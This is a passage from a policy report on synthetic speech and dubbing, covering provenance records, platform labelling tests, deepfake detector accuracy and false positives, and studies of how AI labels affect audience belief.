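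Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Indicator found that labelling depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform that received it.

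Some of the failures began before files were uploaded. Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI website, so other platforms had less provenance information to use. Platforms could do much better when generators marked their files properly. IPTC, the news-industry body that maintains the source-type codes, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the March test that came from OpenAI's models.

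Neither publication tested standalone audio or dubs. Platforms might do better with dubs they make themselves, since Meta, for example, doesn't need metadata to know which reels it has translated. The likely weak point is a dub that someone makes with an outside tool, or downloads from one platform and posts on another.

Both tests also took place before the newest laws applied. From January 2027, California's 2025 amendment will require large platforms to show users the provenance information in a file and forbid them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, it will also require makers of new cameras and recorders to offer a provenance option. Repeating Indicator's test next spring would show whether platforms do better under a legal requirement than they did under voluntary promises.

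Better preservation of records will not settle how platforms should present them. A platform that shows the same warning whenever a record mentions AI revives the accusation that records were meant to prevent, as photographers found when Meta labelled their genuine pictures.

### Can a record expose the speaker?

A detailed record can be dangerous to the person who made the file. It may show when they made it, on what device and with which software. The guide also lets companies store the user's prompt. For synthetic speech, the prompt includes the script, so a company that saved every attempt could reveal drafts the speaker decided not to publish. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and advises companies to get the author's consent before including them.

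Even a modest record can reveal too much about someone who uses a restored voice. If the record names a communication aid as the software, everyone who receives the file can learn that the speaker has a disability. Wexton had told the public about her illness, but another patient might want to send a voice message without disclosing a diagnosis.

People can avoid these risks by leaving the record off, but that may cause problems too. Kaye and Dixon, in a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, note that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself make content seem less trustworthy. If most honest files carried records, a dissident who removed one for safety would look like a forger. This is the most serious objection to the idea that records cast suspicion on nobody, because a missing record becomes more suspicious as the system works better.

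C2PA says it does not want to create a two-tier system, but its answer to whether people should distrust files without credentials begins with "Maybe". It explains that people should assume nothing from the presence or absence of credentials alone, and should consider the source's reputation. That is good advice, but a platform that ranks millions of uploads may find it easier to treat missing credentials as a bad sign.

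The standard's designers reply first that its core record identifies software, and identifies people only if they choose to add an identity assertion.

A second is redaction, which lets a later editor remove an assertion from an earlier record. The editing program overwrites the assertion with zeros and lists the removal in the new manifest. Checking software then confirms that the zeros are there and that the original signature is still valid, under version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026). An editor can delete a source's details this way without destroying the rest of the history, but the record will show that something is missing, which might prompt questions in some countries.

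Organisations can also keep a full private record and publish a redacted one, or encrypt a sensitive assertion so that only people with the key can read it. Earlier guidance from C2PA describes both options. Encryption protects a source from the public but makes it harder for the public to judge the file. It also gives people a reason to steal the key or demand it in court.

WITNESS and the coalition agree that records should not have to name anyone, but they differ on how firmly to guarantee this. The coalition keeps identity optional, recommends a specification for adding it, and leaves the choice to the companies that build the products. WITNESS wants rule-makers to decide this in advance. Its director, Sam Gregory, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that explaining how a piece of media was made should not require revealing who made it.

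WITNESS has the better argument where a government or a dominant platform is involved, because something optional becomes mandatory when a platform makes it a condition of posting. But consent rules need the information that privacy advocates want to leave out. A model who wants to prove that they never approved a propaganda video benefits from a system that records names with approvals, while a patient or a protester benefits from one in which nobody has to sign. A law could meet both needs by requiring a signed approval only when someone uses a realistic clone of another person, and letting people who speak in their own voice, natural or restored, publish without a name.

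## Can detectors separate lawful synthetic speech from forgery?

Signed records and watermarks help only if somebody has added them, and forgers have no reason to. Detectors work from the sound or picture alone, so they don't depend on the maker's cooperation. That appeals to platforms that receive millions of unmarked uploads, and India's rules already push the largest ones towards automated checks. But a detector estimates how a recording was made, while most of the rules compared so far depend on permission, purpose or what the audience believes.

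### What audio detectors learn to find

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes a design that all current audio detectors share. One part extracts measurements from the sound, and a classifier turns them into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic. Developers train the software on recordings they have labeled genuine or fake. They rarely specify what to look for, so the software learns whatever best separates the two groups.

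Detectors usually pick up tiny flaws in the waveform. Many generators produce their sound with a neural codec, a type of software that also erases watermarks, and the codec leaves traces. King describes an experiment in which researchers ran genuine recordings through several neural codecs, without generating any new speech, and used the results to train a detector. The detector then did well on synthetic speech from a generator that was not in its training data, because that generator also used a codec.

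King warns that neural codecs may replace older compression in internet calls and online video. Genuine calls would then carry the same traces as synthetic speech, and a detector that relied on those traces would flag ordinary conversations.

Detectors also learn accidental patterns in their training data. In two widely used research collections, the genuine recordings began and ended with longer silences than the fakes, so software could score well by measuring silence. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, point to the choice of speakers as another source of such patterns. If some voices in a collection are mostly genuine and others mostly fake, a detector partly learns to recognise the speakers. They note that a detector with an error rate below 1 per cent on one dataset can have twenty times that rate on another.

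### What lip-sync detectors learn to find

Some lip-sync detectors examine the pixels around the mouth, and others check whether the mouth matches the sound. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that measures mismatches between lip and head movements. Lips and heads move together when people talk, but lip-sync re-rendering changes the lips and leaves the head movements as filmed. The detector reached an AUC above 97 per cent on research datasets. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

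Chen and Xu (2026), in *LADDER*, followed only the movement of 64 points around the lips. They took each point's height in every frame and calculated how it changed from one frame to the next. Repeating the subtraction three times gives a measure of jerk, or how abruptly the movement speeds up and slows down. They then compared the spread of the jerk with the spread of the heights:

*R* = (standard deviation of jerk) / (standard deviation of height)

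For each of five generators, *R* was 1.12 to 1.48 times its value in real videos. The size of mouth movements was a poor clue, because some generators move the mouth more than real speakers do and one moves it less.

A good dub combines generated lip movements with original footage of the speaker's head and contains jitter from the generator, whether or not the speaker asked for the dub.

### A perfect detector would still flag the dub

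A perfect detector would flag all six test cases, from the dubbed creator to the Biden robocall, because a model generated the speech in each.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) shows that a real product detects cloned speech about equally well whether the words are harmless or malicious. The researchers wrote 640 sentences, half of them ordinary business talk and half typical of fraud, such as urgent requests for a security code. Eight native speakers of American English recorded each sentence, and the researchers made an equal number of clones with eight open-source systems. The detector caught 99.6 per cent of the clones that spoke harmless sentences and 99.5 per cent of those that spoke malicious ones.

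Most of the researchers work for Resemble AI, which sells both the detector and voice cloning, and they present this result as an advantage. European data protection law favours software that can monitor a phone call without processing what people say. But a detector that ignores the words cannot distinguish a fraudulent demand from an appointment reminder. A developer could add a program that transcribes the call and searches for requests for money. That program would have to process everyone's conversations, and it could also flag a real daughter asking for money in an emergency.

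Some researchers go further and label dubs as fakes in their datasets. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2024) built *PolyGlotFake* from 766 real videos in seven languages by transcribing and translating the speech, cloning the voices and re-rendering the mouths. AI dubbing uses the same steps, but all 14,472 resulting videos went into the "fake" class. The researchers were worried about translation services such as HeyGen, which they saw as an easy way to make convincing forgeries. Chen and Xu were still using the dataset in 2026. A detector tested on it is marked correct for flagging the dubbed creator's reel, so high accuracy doesn't show whether it can avoid flagging lawful speech.

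### How detectors perform on real material

The best-known test of detectors on material from outside the laboratory uses data that is now two years old. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, in 52 languages, that people flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most of it came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs such as mouth movements that didn't match the sound.

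Open-source detectors did very badly. AASIST, a standard audio detector, had a near-perfect AUC on the research data its developers used, but only 43 per cent in this test, which is worse than guessing. On average, AUC fell by 48 per cent for audio detectors and 50 per cent for video detectors. The best commercial products correctly classified 89 per cent of the audio and 78 per cent of the video.

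People mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves, which made the test harder than a platform's ordinary uploads. But the labelling method inflated the commercial detectors' scores, because when labellers could not trace an audio clip, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

The researchers labelled anything that AI had generated or manipulated as fake. They therefore counted the video in a dubbed clip as real if the picture was untouched and as fake if the lips had been re-rendered. Labellers commonly confused the two cases, even though they were professionals or had trained for the work.

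Commercial audio detectors have since become much better at finding clones in short English clips. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scores them on 4,524 clips whose labels the company keeps private. In one round, four of 16 systems were right more than 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged between 1.5 and 6.2 per cent of genuine speech. In a later round, 13 of 28 systems passed 95 per cent, and the leader, Neural Defend, reached 99.93 per cent. Podonos sells voice evaluation, and Resemble AI, which led the earlier round, has been a customer.

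The choice of detector matters a lot, however. In the round with 16 systems, one commercial detector flagged 54 per cent of genuine clips as fake, and none of the nine open-source ones was right more than 63 per cent of the time. One of those nine labelled every clip fake and still scored 50 per cent, because half the clips were fake. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for anyone worried about false positives.

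### New generators, calls and mixed audio

Detectors do worst on speech from generators built after the detectors were trained. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors, without further training, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. It reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. The best detector's rate was 29 per cent, and five did about as badly as guessing or worse. No detector got below 41 per cent on Seed-VC, which converts one person's speech into another's voice.

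The equal error rate of the best of the eight detectors rose from 26.7 to 48.4 per cent when the researchers compressed the synthetic clips as low-quality MP3 files. Reducing the clips to roughly telephone quality raised it only to 29.5 per cent. Adding white noise lowered it to 17.4 per cent, but the researchers altered only the synthetic clips, so the detector may have been picking up the noise itself.

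During a real call, software suppresses noise, cancels echo and compresses the speech, while some of the sound is lost in transmission. *RTCFake* (2026) therefore introduces 600 hours of speech sent through mainstream communication platforms. It is the first large collection of its kind, so most published detector scores come from audio that never passed through a call.

Many lawful recordings are also only partly synthetic. A dub often lays a cloned voice over the original street noise, and a forger may add a synthetic crowd to a genuine speech. *MixedTruth* (2026) offers 4,917 hours of such mixtures and argues that a single label, real or synthetic, cannot describe them. Its system judges speech and background separately and beat existing detectors. A reviewer could use its output to identify a synthetic voice over a genuine background, which describes a dub better than "fake" does.

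A detector's threshold can wrongly flag many more genuine videos when the detector is used on a new kind of video. Chen and Xu set theirs to wrongly flag 1 per cent of genuine videos in the training collection. The same threshold flagged 21 to 35 per cent of genuine videos in a second collection and, depending on the language, 35 to 78 per cent in PolyGlotFake. This happened even though they had first converted all the lip measurements to the same frame rate to remove a separate source of error. High frame rates were associated with genuine videos in French and with fakes in Russian.

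The researchers adjusted the threshold using only 20 genuine videos from the new source, and the false-positive rate fell to 3.5 per cent or less. A platform could do the same for each language and type of upload.

### Genuine speech that detectors mistake for fake

Software that cleans up noisy recordings leaves traces similar to those of voice generators. *AUDDT* (2025), a set of tools for testing detectors, reports that one detector classified 82 per cent of genuine speech as fake after enhancement. A detector could therefore flag a genuine podcast recording as fake because the podcaster removed the hum of a fridge.

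In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) come closest to treating harmless processing as a separate class. They sorted speech into four groups: genuine, synthetic, processed genuine, and processed synthetic. The processing repaired the sound or changed the voice quality, for instance by making it breathier, but kept the speaker and the words the same. In one test, their detector separated processed from unprocessed speech almost perfectly. But it misclassified 683 of 2,000 processed genuine clips as synthetic and made the opposite mistake with 229.

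A version of the detector that had not been trained on one repair program's output accepted only about 12 per cent of the genuine recordings cleaned with that program. After training on examples, it accepted about 88 per cent. The detector may need the same training for every new repair program, as watermarking systems do for new neural codecs.

None of the four groups contains a consented dub or a patient's restored voice. Published datasets that treat these as a lawful class are hard to find, if any exist. Including such a class would mainly show that detectors can't separate lawful synthetic speech from forgery using the audio signal alone.

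Few studies have tested detectors on different kinds of speakers, and their results disagree. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which detectors wrongly flagged men more often than women. *SCDF* (2025) also found more errors for men. Müller and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point between men and women in a newer commercial system, but they tested only native speakers of American English aged 20 to 55. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports no bias on genuine speech by age, gender, ethnicity or first language, and says the few mistakes involved poor recordings.

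That last result is reassuring about accents, though it covers only one detector. Recording conditions look like the greater risk. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* criticises test sets for relying on clean, read speech. It tested detectors on nine kinds of genuine speech and found weaknesses.

Published tests of detectors on genuine dysarthric speech, or on speech from communication aids, are very hard to find, so nobody can say how often the software would label a patient's natural voice fake. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), a speech-language pathologist mistook 30 per cent of cloned samples for real recordings and heard the speech disorder in all of them, but this tested one expert's hearing rather than detection software.

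### One million clips

Even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people, because deceptive speech is rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 clips. Of these, 50,000 contain synthetic speech, and 1,000 of those are deceptive. The platform's detector catches 95 per cent of synthetic speech and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine speech. These numbers are illustrative, though the 1 per cent is within the range found in recent tests.

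The detector flags 47,500 synthetic clips and 9,500 genuine ones, or 57,000 in all. If it catches deceptive and lawful clones equally well, 950 of the flagged clips are deceptive, and the platform misses the other 50. The share of flagged clips that are deceptive is

(*D* × *c*) / (*S* × *c* + *G* × *f*)

where *D* is the number of deceptive clips, *S* the number of synthetic clips, *G* the number of genuine clips, *c* the share of synthetic speech caught and *f* the false-positive rate. Here it is 950 / 57,000, or about 1.7 per cent.

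Only the false-positive rate varies in the table. The 0.42 per cent rate comes from *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which tested Neural Defend's detector on 117,841 genuine recordings and on fakes from 31 open-source generators. The 2.5 per cent rate is Resemble AI's in the Podonos round with 16 systems. The 5.6 per cent rate is from the top detector in DFBench, a 2025 ranking.

| False-positive rate | Genuine clips flagged | All clips flagged | Share that is deceptive |
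|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 47,500 | 2.0% |
| 0.42% | 3,990 | 51,490 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 57,000 | 1.7% |
| 2.5% | 23,750 | 71,250 | 1.3% |
| 5.6% | 53,200 | 100,700 | 0.9% |

A better detector greatly helps people with genuine recordings, since the number wrongly flagged falls from 53,200 to none. It does little to isolate deceptive clips, which never make up more than 2 per cent of those flagged, because only 2 per cent of synthetic clips are deceptive.

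Information from outside the signal can help separate lawful synthetic speech from forgery. Suppose the platform already knows that 40,000 of the lawful synthetic clips are its own dubs or have a reliable record, and leaves them out. With the original 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detector now flags 19,000 clips, of which 950 are deceptive. The deceptive share of flagged clips triples to 5 per cent without any change to the detector.

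### Wrong flags that have caused harm

The best-documented case involved metadata instead of a detector. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI", relying partly on metadata that editing programs write into files. Photographers complained that real pictures received the label after minor retouching. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on one of his photographs and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

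Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024 and acknowledged that the old label had not always matched people's expectations. In September it moved the notice into a post's menu if AI tools had only edited the content, and kept it in view if they had generated all of it. The software had often read the files correctly, but the label described small edits in the same words as fabrications. Even an accurate detector would lead to the same mistake if a platform turned its score into a single label. Meta's change could also move the notice out of view on a forgery made by changing a few words in a genuine recording, since that is also an edit.

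Detectors have also helped discredit real evidence. In October 2023, a free tool called AI or Not labeled a photograph of a burned body as AI-generated. Israel had released the photograph after the Hamas attack, and people shared the tool's result as proof that the image was fake. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, examined the photograph and found no sign of AI generation.

People also reject genuine recordings without using detection software. Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, appeared in a New Year video at the end of 2018 after months of illness, and his stiff manner led opponents to call it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Later examinations found no evidence of manipulation, and Bongo had suffered a stroke, which can alter the face and speech. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked audio clips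 as fabrications. Analysts for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but reached no firm verdict on the first.

Suspicion of real speech may now be common. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analysed answers from 1,768 players of an online game of spotting fake audio. They were less accurate on real recordings than on most kinds of fake. The players knew that some clips were fake, so they were probably warier than someone answering the phone.

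### Harms that remain predictions

Voice checks are the most worrying use of detectors for people with restored voices. A bank that identifies callers by voice may use one program to compare the caller with a stored voiceprint and another to reject synthetic speech. Wexton's clone might pass the first, since cloning companies compete on similarity scores, but a good detector would reject it, and a better one would exclude her more reliably.

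A natural but impaired voice could fail at the earlier step, speaker verification. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) compared Dutch speakers before and after surgery for oral cancer. Verification software performed worse on speech affected by the surgery, and the more severe the effect, the worse it performed. This loss of accuracy was measured in a laboratory, and public records of a bank or agency turning someone away because of it are hard to find, perhaps because callers who fail the check rarely learn why.

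There is also little evidence of lost reach or income. A wrongly flagged creator might lose viewers if the platform recommends the video less, or income if sponsors avoid anything that looks fake. Only the platforms can compare wrongly flagged videos with similar unflagged ones, and they do not appear to have published that comparison. The photographers' complaints in 2024 were about their reputation for honest work, and nobody showed how much money a label had cost them.

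### Detectors as a way of sorting work

Supporters of detectors reply that software can rank uploads so that people review the most likely forgeries first, leaving the decisions to them. This is a good argument for a newsroom checking one suspicious recording, which is much more likely to be fake than a typical upload to a platform. It is weaker for a platform screening a million clips. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 57,000 flagged clips would take 4,750 hours and find 950 deceptive ones.

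Ranking clips by detector score alone would also order them poorly. The score rises with traces of synthesis, so an honest dub exported at high quality could rank above a forgery compressed to hide those traces. A platform would do better to review a clip when several facts coincide: the detector gives it a high score, the voice resembles someone other than the account's owner, the post has no label, and somebody has complained. If somebody had posted the Biden robocall online, it would have met the first three conditions. The Adams calls would not be reviewed if the mayor's own office posted them, because the voice would match the account.

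Human reviewers need to do more than watch and listen. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026), ten viewers judged real videos correctly 92 per cent of the time but recognised only 35 to 37 per cent of the lip-synced fakes. The sample was very small, though the fakes came from Wav2Lip, a 2020 tool that newer ones have surpassed. Chandra and colleagues' labellers did better because they looked for the original recording and checked who had published it. Even so, when the team leader rechecked a sample, he or she disagreed with the labellers on 7.9 per cent of the audio.

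Safeguards for people whose speech a detector flags should match the consequences of the flag. Sending a clip to a reviewer does the speaker little harm, so a low threshold is acceptable there. Adding a public label should require a higher threshold, and a score alone should never be enough to remove a clip or refuse a caller. Platforms should set each threshold using genuine recordings in their users' languages and from their users' devices, and publish the false-positive rate for each group. The rate for people with speech disorders matters most, because hardly anyone has measured it.

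An appeal is useful only if the speaker knows about the decision and can submit evidence that fits the case. Someone whose genuine recording was flagged could supply the original file. A creator who uses synthetic speech for dubbing needs to be able to show permission, so a form that offers only "this is not AI" leaves them no truthful way to appeal.

The EU's Digital Services Act grants some of these rights. A platform that removes or demotes a post, or stops paying for it, must tell the user why and say whether it used automated means. Except on smaller platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint. The Act's list of restrictions does not mention labels, so a creator whose real voice is mistakenly labelled "AI" may have no right to a reason or an appeal unless the label also reduces the post's reach. Voice checks by banks fall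 outside these provisions. The practical safeguard there is for the bank to offer a second, non-spoken way to prove identity before a caller fails the voice check.

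## What labels do to audiences

An accurate "AI-generated" label can still be unfair to the speaker. Universal labelling does little harm to the creator of a dubbed video if viewers learn from the label only how the video was made. But if they also begin to doubt what the creator says, the rule penalises honest publishers who comply, while forgers leave the label off.

The European Commission wants labels to help people make informed decisions, but most experiments measure outcomes such as whether people believe a post, would share it or change their opinions because of it. A drop in belief can count in favour of a labelling rule if the post is a forgery, but against it if the post is a faithful translation.

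### "AI-generated" compared with "misleading"

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared process labels, which describe how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. They ran two online experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

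Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 puts the average person who saw the label at the 44th percentile of those who saw none. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

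The "AI-generated" label had no statistically significant effect in either experiment on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post. That may suit a regulator who wants to inform people without discouraging them from passing on lawful content, but slowing the spread of forgeries would require a different label.

Participants also rated the "AI-generated" label much better than "misleading" at explaining how the image was made, by 0.65 standard deviations in the second experiment. But they thought the "AI-generated" label also helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it gave no information about that.

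Every image in both experiments was misleading, so the results can't show how a label affects an honest post. Wittenberg and colleagues call for tests on harmless content and on video and audio.

Later studies of images differ on the size of the effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, surveyed 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants' belief that the event in an AI-made image had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations when the image was labeled "AI-generated" and by 0.28 when it was labeled "Misleading", so it made no measurable difference whether the label described how the image was made or the harm it might do. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they thought it truthful, which is the effect a rule about origin should have.

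Some words imply deceit. MIT's Sloan business school describes research in which Epstein, Rand and two colleagues asked people which content various terms suited. People linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" most strongly with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Businesses that dislike having their honest work classed as a deep fake are therefore right that the term suggests deception, and the EU was wise to keep it off its public icons.

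### Accurate headlines with an AI label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on accurate content as well as false content. In their first study, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written some of the headlines in each half, and people had written the rest. The researchers varied which headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they were to share them.

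The label "AI-generated" lowered headlines' ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for the label "False". The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label slightly reduced belief in accurate reporting. Human-written headlines were also rated lower when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated.

The second study, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, looked for the cause by telling some participants what "AI-generated" meant. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no statistically significant effect in either group. It lowered ratings among participants told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and lowered them about as much among those given no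 definition. People apparently assume that AI did all the work when the label isn't explained.

This finding is useful for AI dubbing, where a person chose the subject, performed the piece and stands behind the message, and software replaced the words and the voice. Viewers who read "AI-generated" may give the creator no credit for their part. But a short label may not work as well as the definitions did. Altay and Gilardi made participants answer a question about the definition and then showed it to them again, whereas someone scrolling through reels would glance at a label once.

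AI labels may affect true and false content differently. The Debrief, a science and technology news site, describes a study in the Journal of Science Communication in which the labels made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. If this effect is common, labels would most harm creators who dub reliable science channels.

Research on advertising is more reassuring. TV Technology's *Study* describes a test of four AI labels on video adverts with 900 Americans: text in the first three seconds, text from the fourth to the sixth second, text throughout, and an icon throughout. None harmed the adverts' performance on measures including brand choice, memory and how much people liked the advert. This is some of the closest evidence for the executive avatar, because the videos were ordinary and the labels resembled what the law requires. But the sample was small for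 detecting slight effects. If the researchers split it evenly into five groups, each had about 180 people, and a comparison of that size would detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time.

### People who know that a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested videos of people speaking, so it is more relevant to synthetic speech than studies of headlines and still images. The researchers made their own deepfakes so that nobody would recognise them. One showed a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to a bribe, and another showed a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it was a deepfake, some read only that deepfakes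 exist, and some read nothing. Participants then judged whether the person was guilty.

In the second experiment, which gives the clearest comparison, 86.5 per cent of those who watched the fake confession without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video. After the specific warning, 47.1 per cent did. In a control group, which watched a version where slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words, 10.4 per cent did. In the third experiment, the warning reduced the share from 87.5 to 56 per cent.

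The warning failed even for some people who believed it. In the first experiment, 52 people read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The groups were small, and the 47.1 per cent figure comes from a group of 34 people. The researchers also accept that the fictional setting may explain part of the result. Participants knew nothing about Carter beyond a short introduction and the video. People don't consider a film character innocent just because the film is fiction, and participants may have judged Carter the same way. Voters who already have opinions about a candidate might react differently.

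Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports similar findings for politicians. Support for them fell even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checking did not fully repair the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that discrediting the witness who makes an accusation in a deepfake did not strengthen a warning.

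Labels on written arguments have similarly weak effects on opinion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, and labeling them as AI-generated did not reduce this effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered the perceived accuracy of such texts but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

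These results are discouraging for the use of labels against forged speech. If the Biden robocall had begun with a notice that the voice was synthetic, some voters might still have stayed at home. If the propaganda videos had been labeled, viewers might still have come away with the impression that Traoré had enthusiastic supporters. But a nutritionist whose talk is dubbed into Hindi wants viewers to rely on the words after reading the label, and apparently many would.

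Warnings can also make genuine recordings less persuasive. In the second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some people that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, and the share who judged him guilty based on the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A politician who falsely calls a recording a deepfake might achieve a similar effect. The general warning that deepfakes exist did not convince people that the real video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings, which would include a platform's notice about AI above every video.

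### Do labels make everything else seem genuine?

If a platform labels some synthetic clips, people may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from work on fact-checking, where a "false" tag on some headlines made untagged ones more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), that effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

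Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each participant 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI-made images and six with genuine news photographs. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. These groups rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than participants who saw no labels. That difference is 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect on labelled images. The increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011).

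Much of the gain may therefore have gone to photographs that deserved it. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to settle this. It was also young and well educated, with an average age of 31.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect in headlines and found none. In their second study, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on a six-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). As a share of the scale, the gain is 0.8 percentage points (−0.8 to 2.2). The German result of 1.9 points lies inside this interval, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both are compatible with a small increase in trust.

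Some increase would be reasonable. Take the earlier example of a million clips, of which 50,000 are synthetic and 1,000 of those deceptive. Suppose the platform labels a third of the lawful synthetic clips and none of the forgeries. The synthetic share of unlabelled clips then falls from 5 to 3.4 per cent, so viewers are right to think an unlabelled clip slightly more likely to be genuine. But the deceptive share rises from 0.1 to 0.102 per cent, because the labels have removed only honest clips from the group. Viewers who feel safer from forgery because a clip has no label are therefore mistaken.

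Labeling everything synthetic would solve this problem, but tests by Indicator and The Washington Post suggest that platforms cannot yet do it. A label's effect also depends on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles written by people. Telling readers that AI wrote a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label on a dub may therefore matter less in a feed where nearly everything is dubbed.

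Labels could also lose force with repeated exposure. TechNet's coalition predicted this label fatigue, and earlier research cited by Wittenberg and colleagues gives the prediction some support. They could not measure the effect themselves because each of their participants saw only one post.

### How far the results apply to speech

The label experiments described so far used headlines, policy texts, still images, adverts and staged video confessions. None tested a dub, a restored voice or a phone call, so the results may not apply to those uses.

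A written label stays on the screen, yet some of Wittenberg's participants said they had not noticed the small banner under the image. A spoken notice is harder to miss when it plays, but listeners cannot look back at it, and those who join late never hear it. Its effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.14 standard deviations.

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in the picture had happened. A dubbed interview did happen, but the speech viewers hear was added later. A viewer could know that the interview took place without knowing that the speaker never said those words, so a test of dubbing labels would need to ask about the event, the wording and the voice separately.

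*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared fabricated political scandals in deepfake video, synthetic audio and text, with 443 participants. The deepfakes produced false memories, but they were not consistently more effective than text. This suggests that video may not be uniquely persuasive. The study didn't test labels, so it doesn't show that a label on speech works like a label on text.

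Nobody had heard of John Carter, so experiments on spoken warnings should also include people who know the voice well, such as voters listening to a president or a daughter listening to her father.

### How the EU tested its icons

The European Commission offers three free icons: a basic one with the letters "AI", one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. In *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the Commission reports that the basic icon did better on every measure in user tests when text such as "modified" accompanied it. According to Dignited, the tests took place across member states and looked at whether people noticed the icons and found them clear.

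This fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that people decide for themselves what "AI" means unless somebody explains it. But the Commission's page gives no sample size or scores, so readers cannot tell how much the text helped. Noticing and understanding an icon are also closer to what the Commission wants from a label than believing or sharing the content. The tests are evidence that people can recognise the label, but they don't show whether it makes an honest dub less credible.

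The Code of Practice's drafters changed their minds about how much detail labels should include. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, welcomed the first draft's distinction between degrees of AI use, because people may take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that AI made everything, and it also called for user testing. The second draft dropped the distinction between generated and assisted content, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft Code of Practice* shows, but the final icons restored a version of it.

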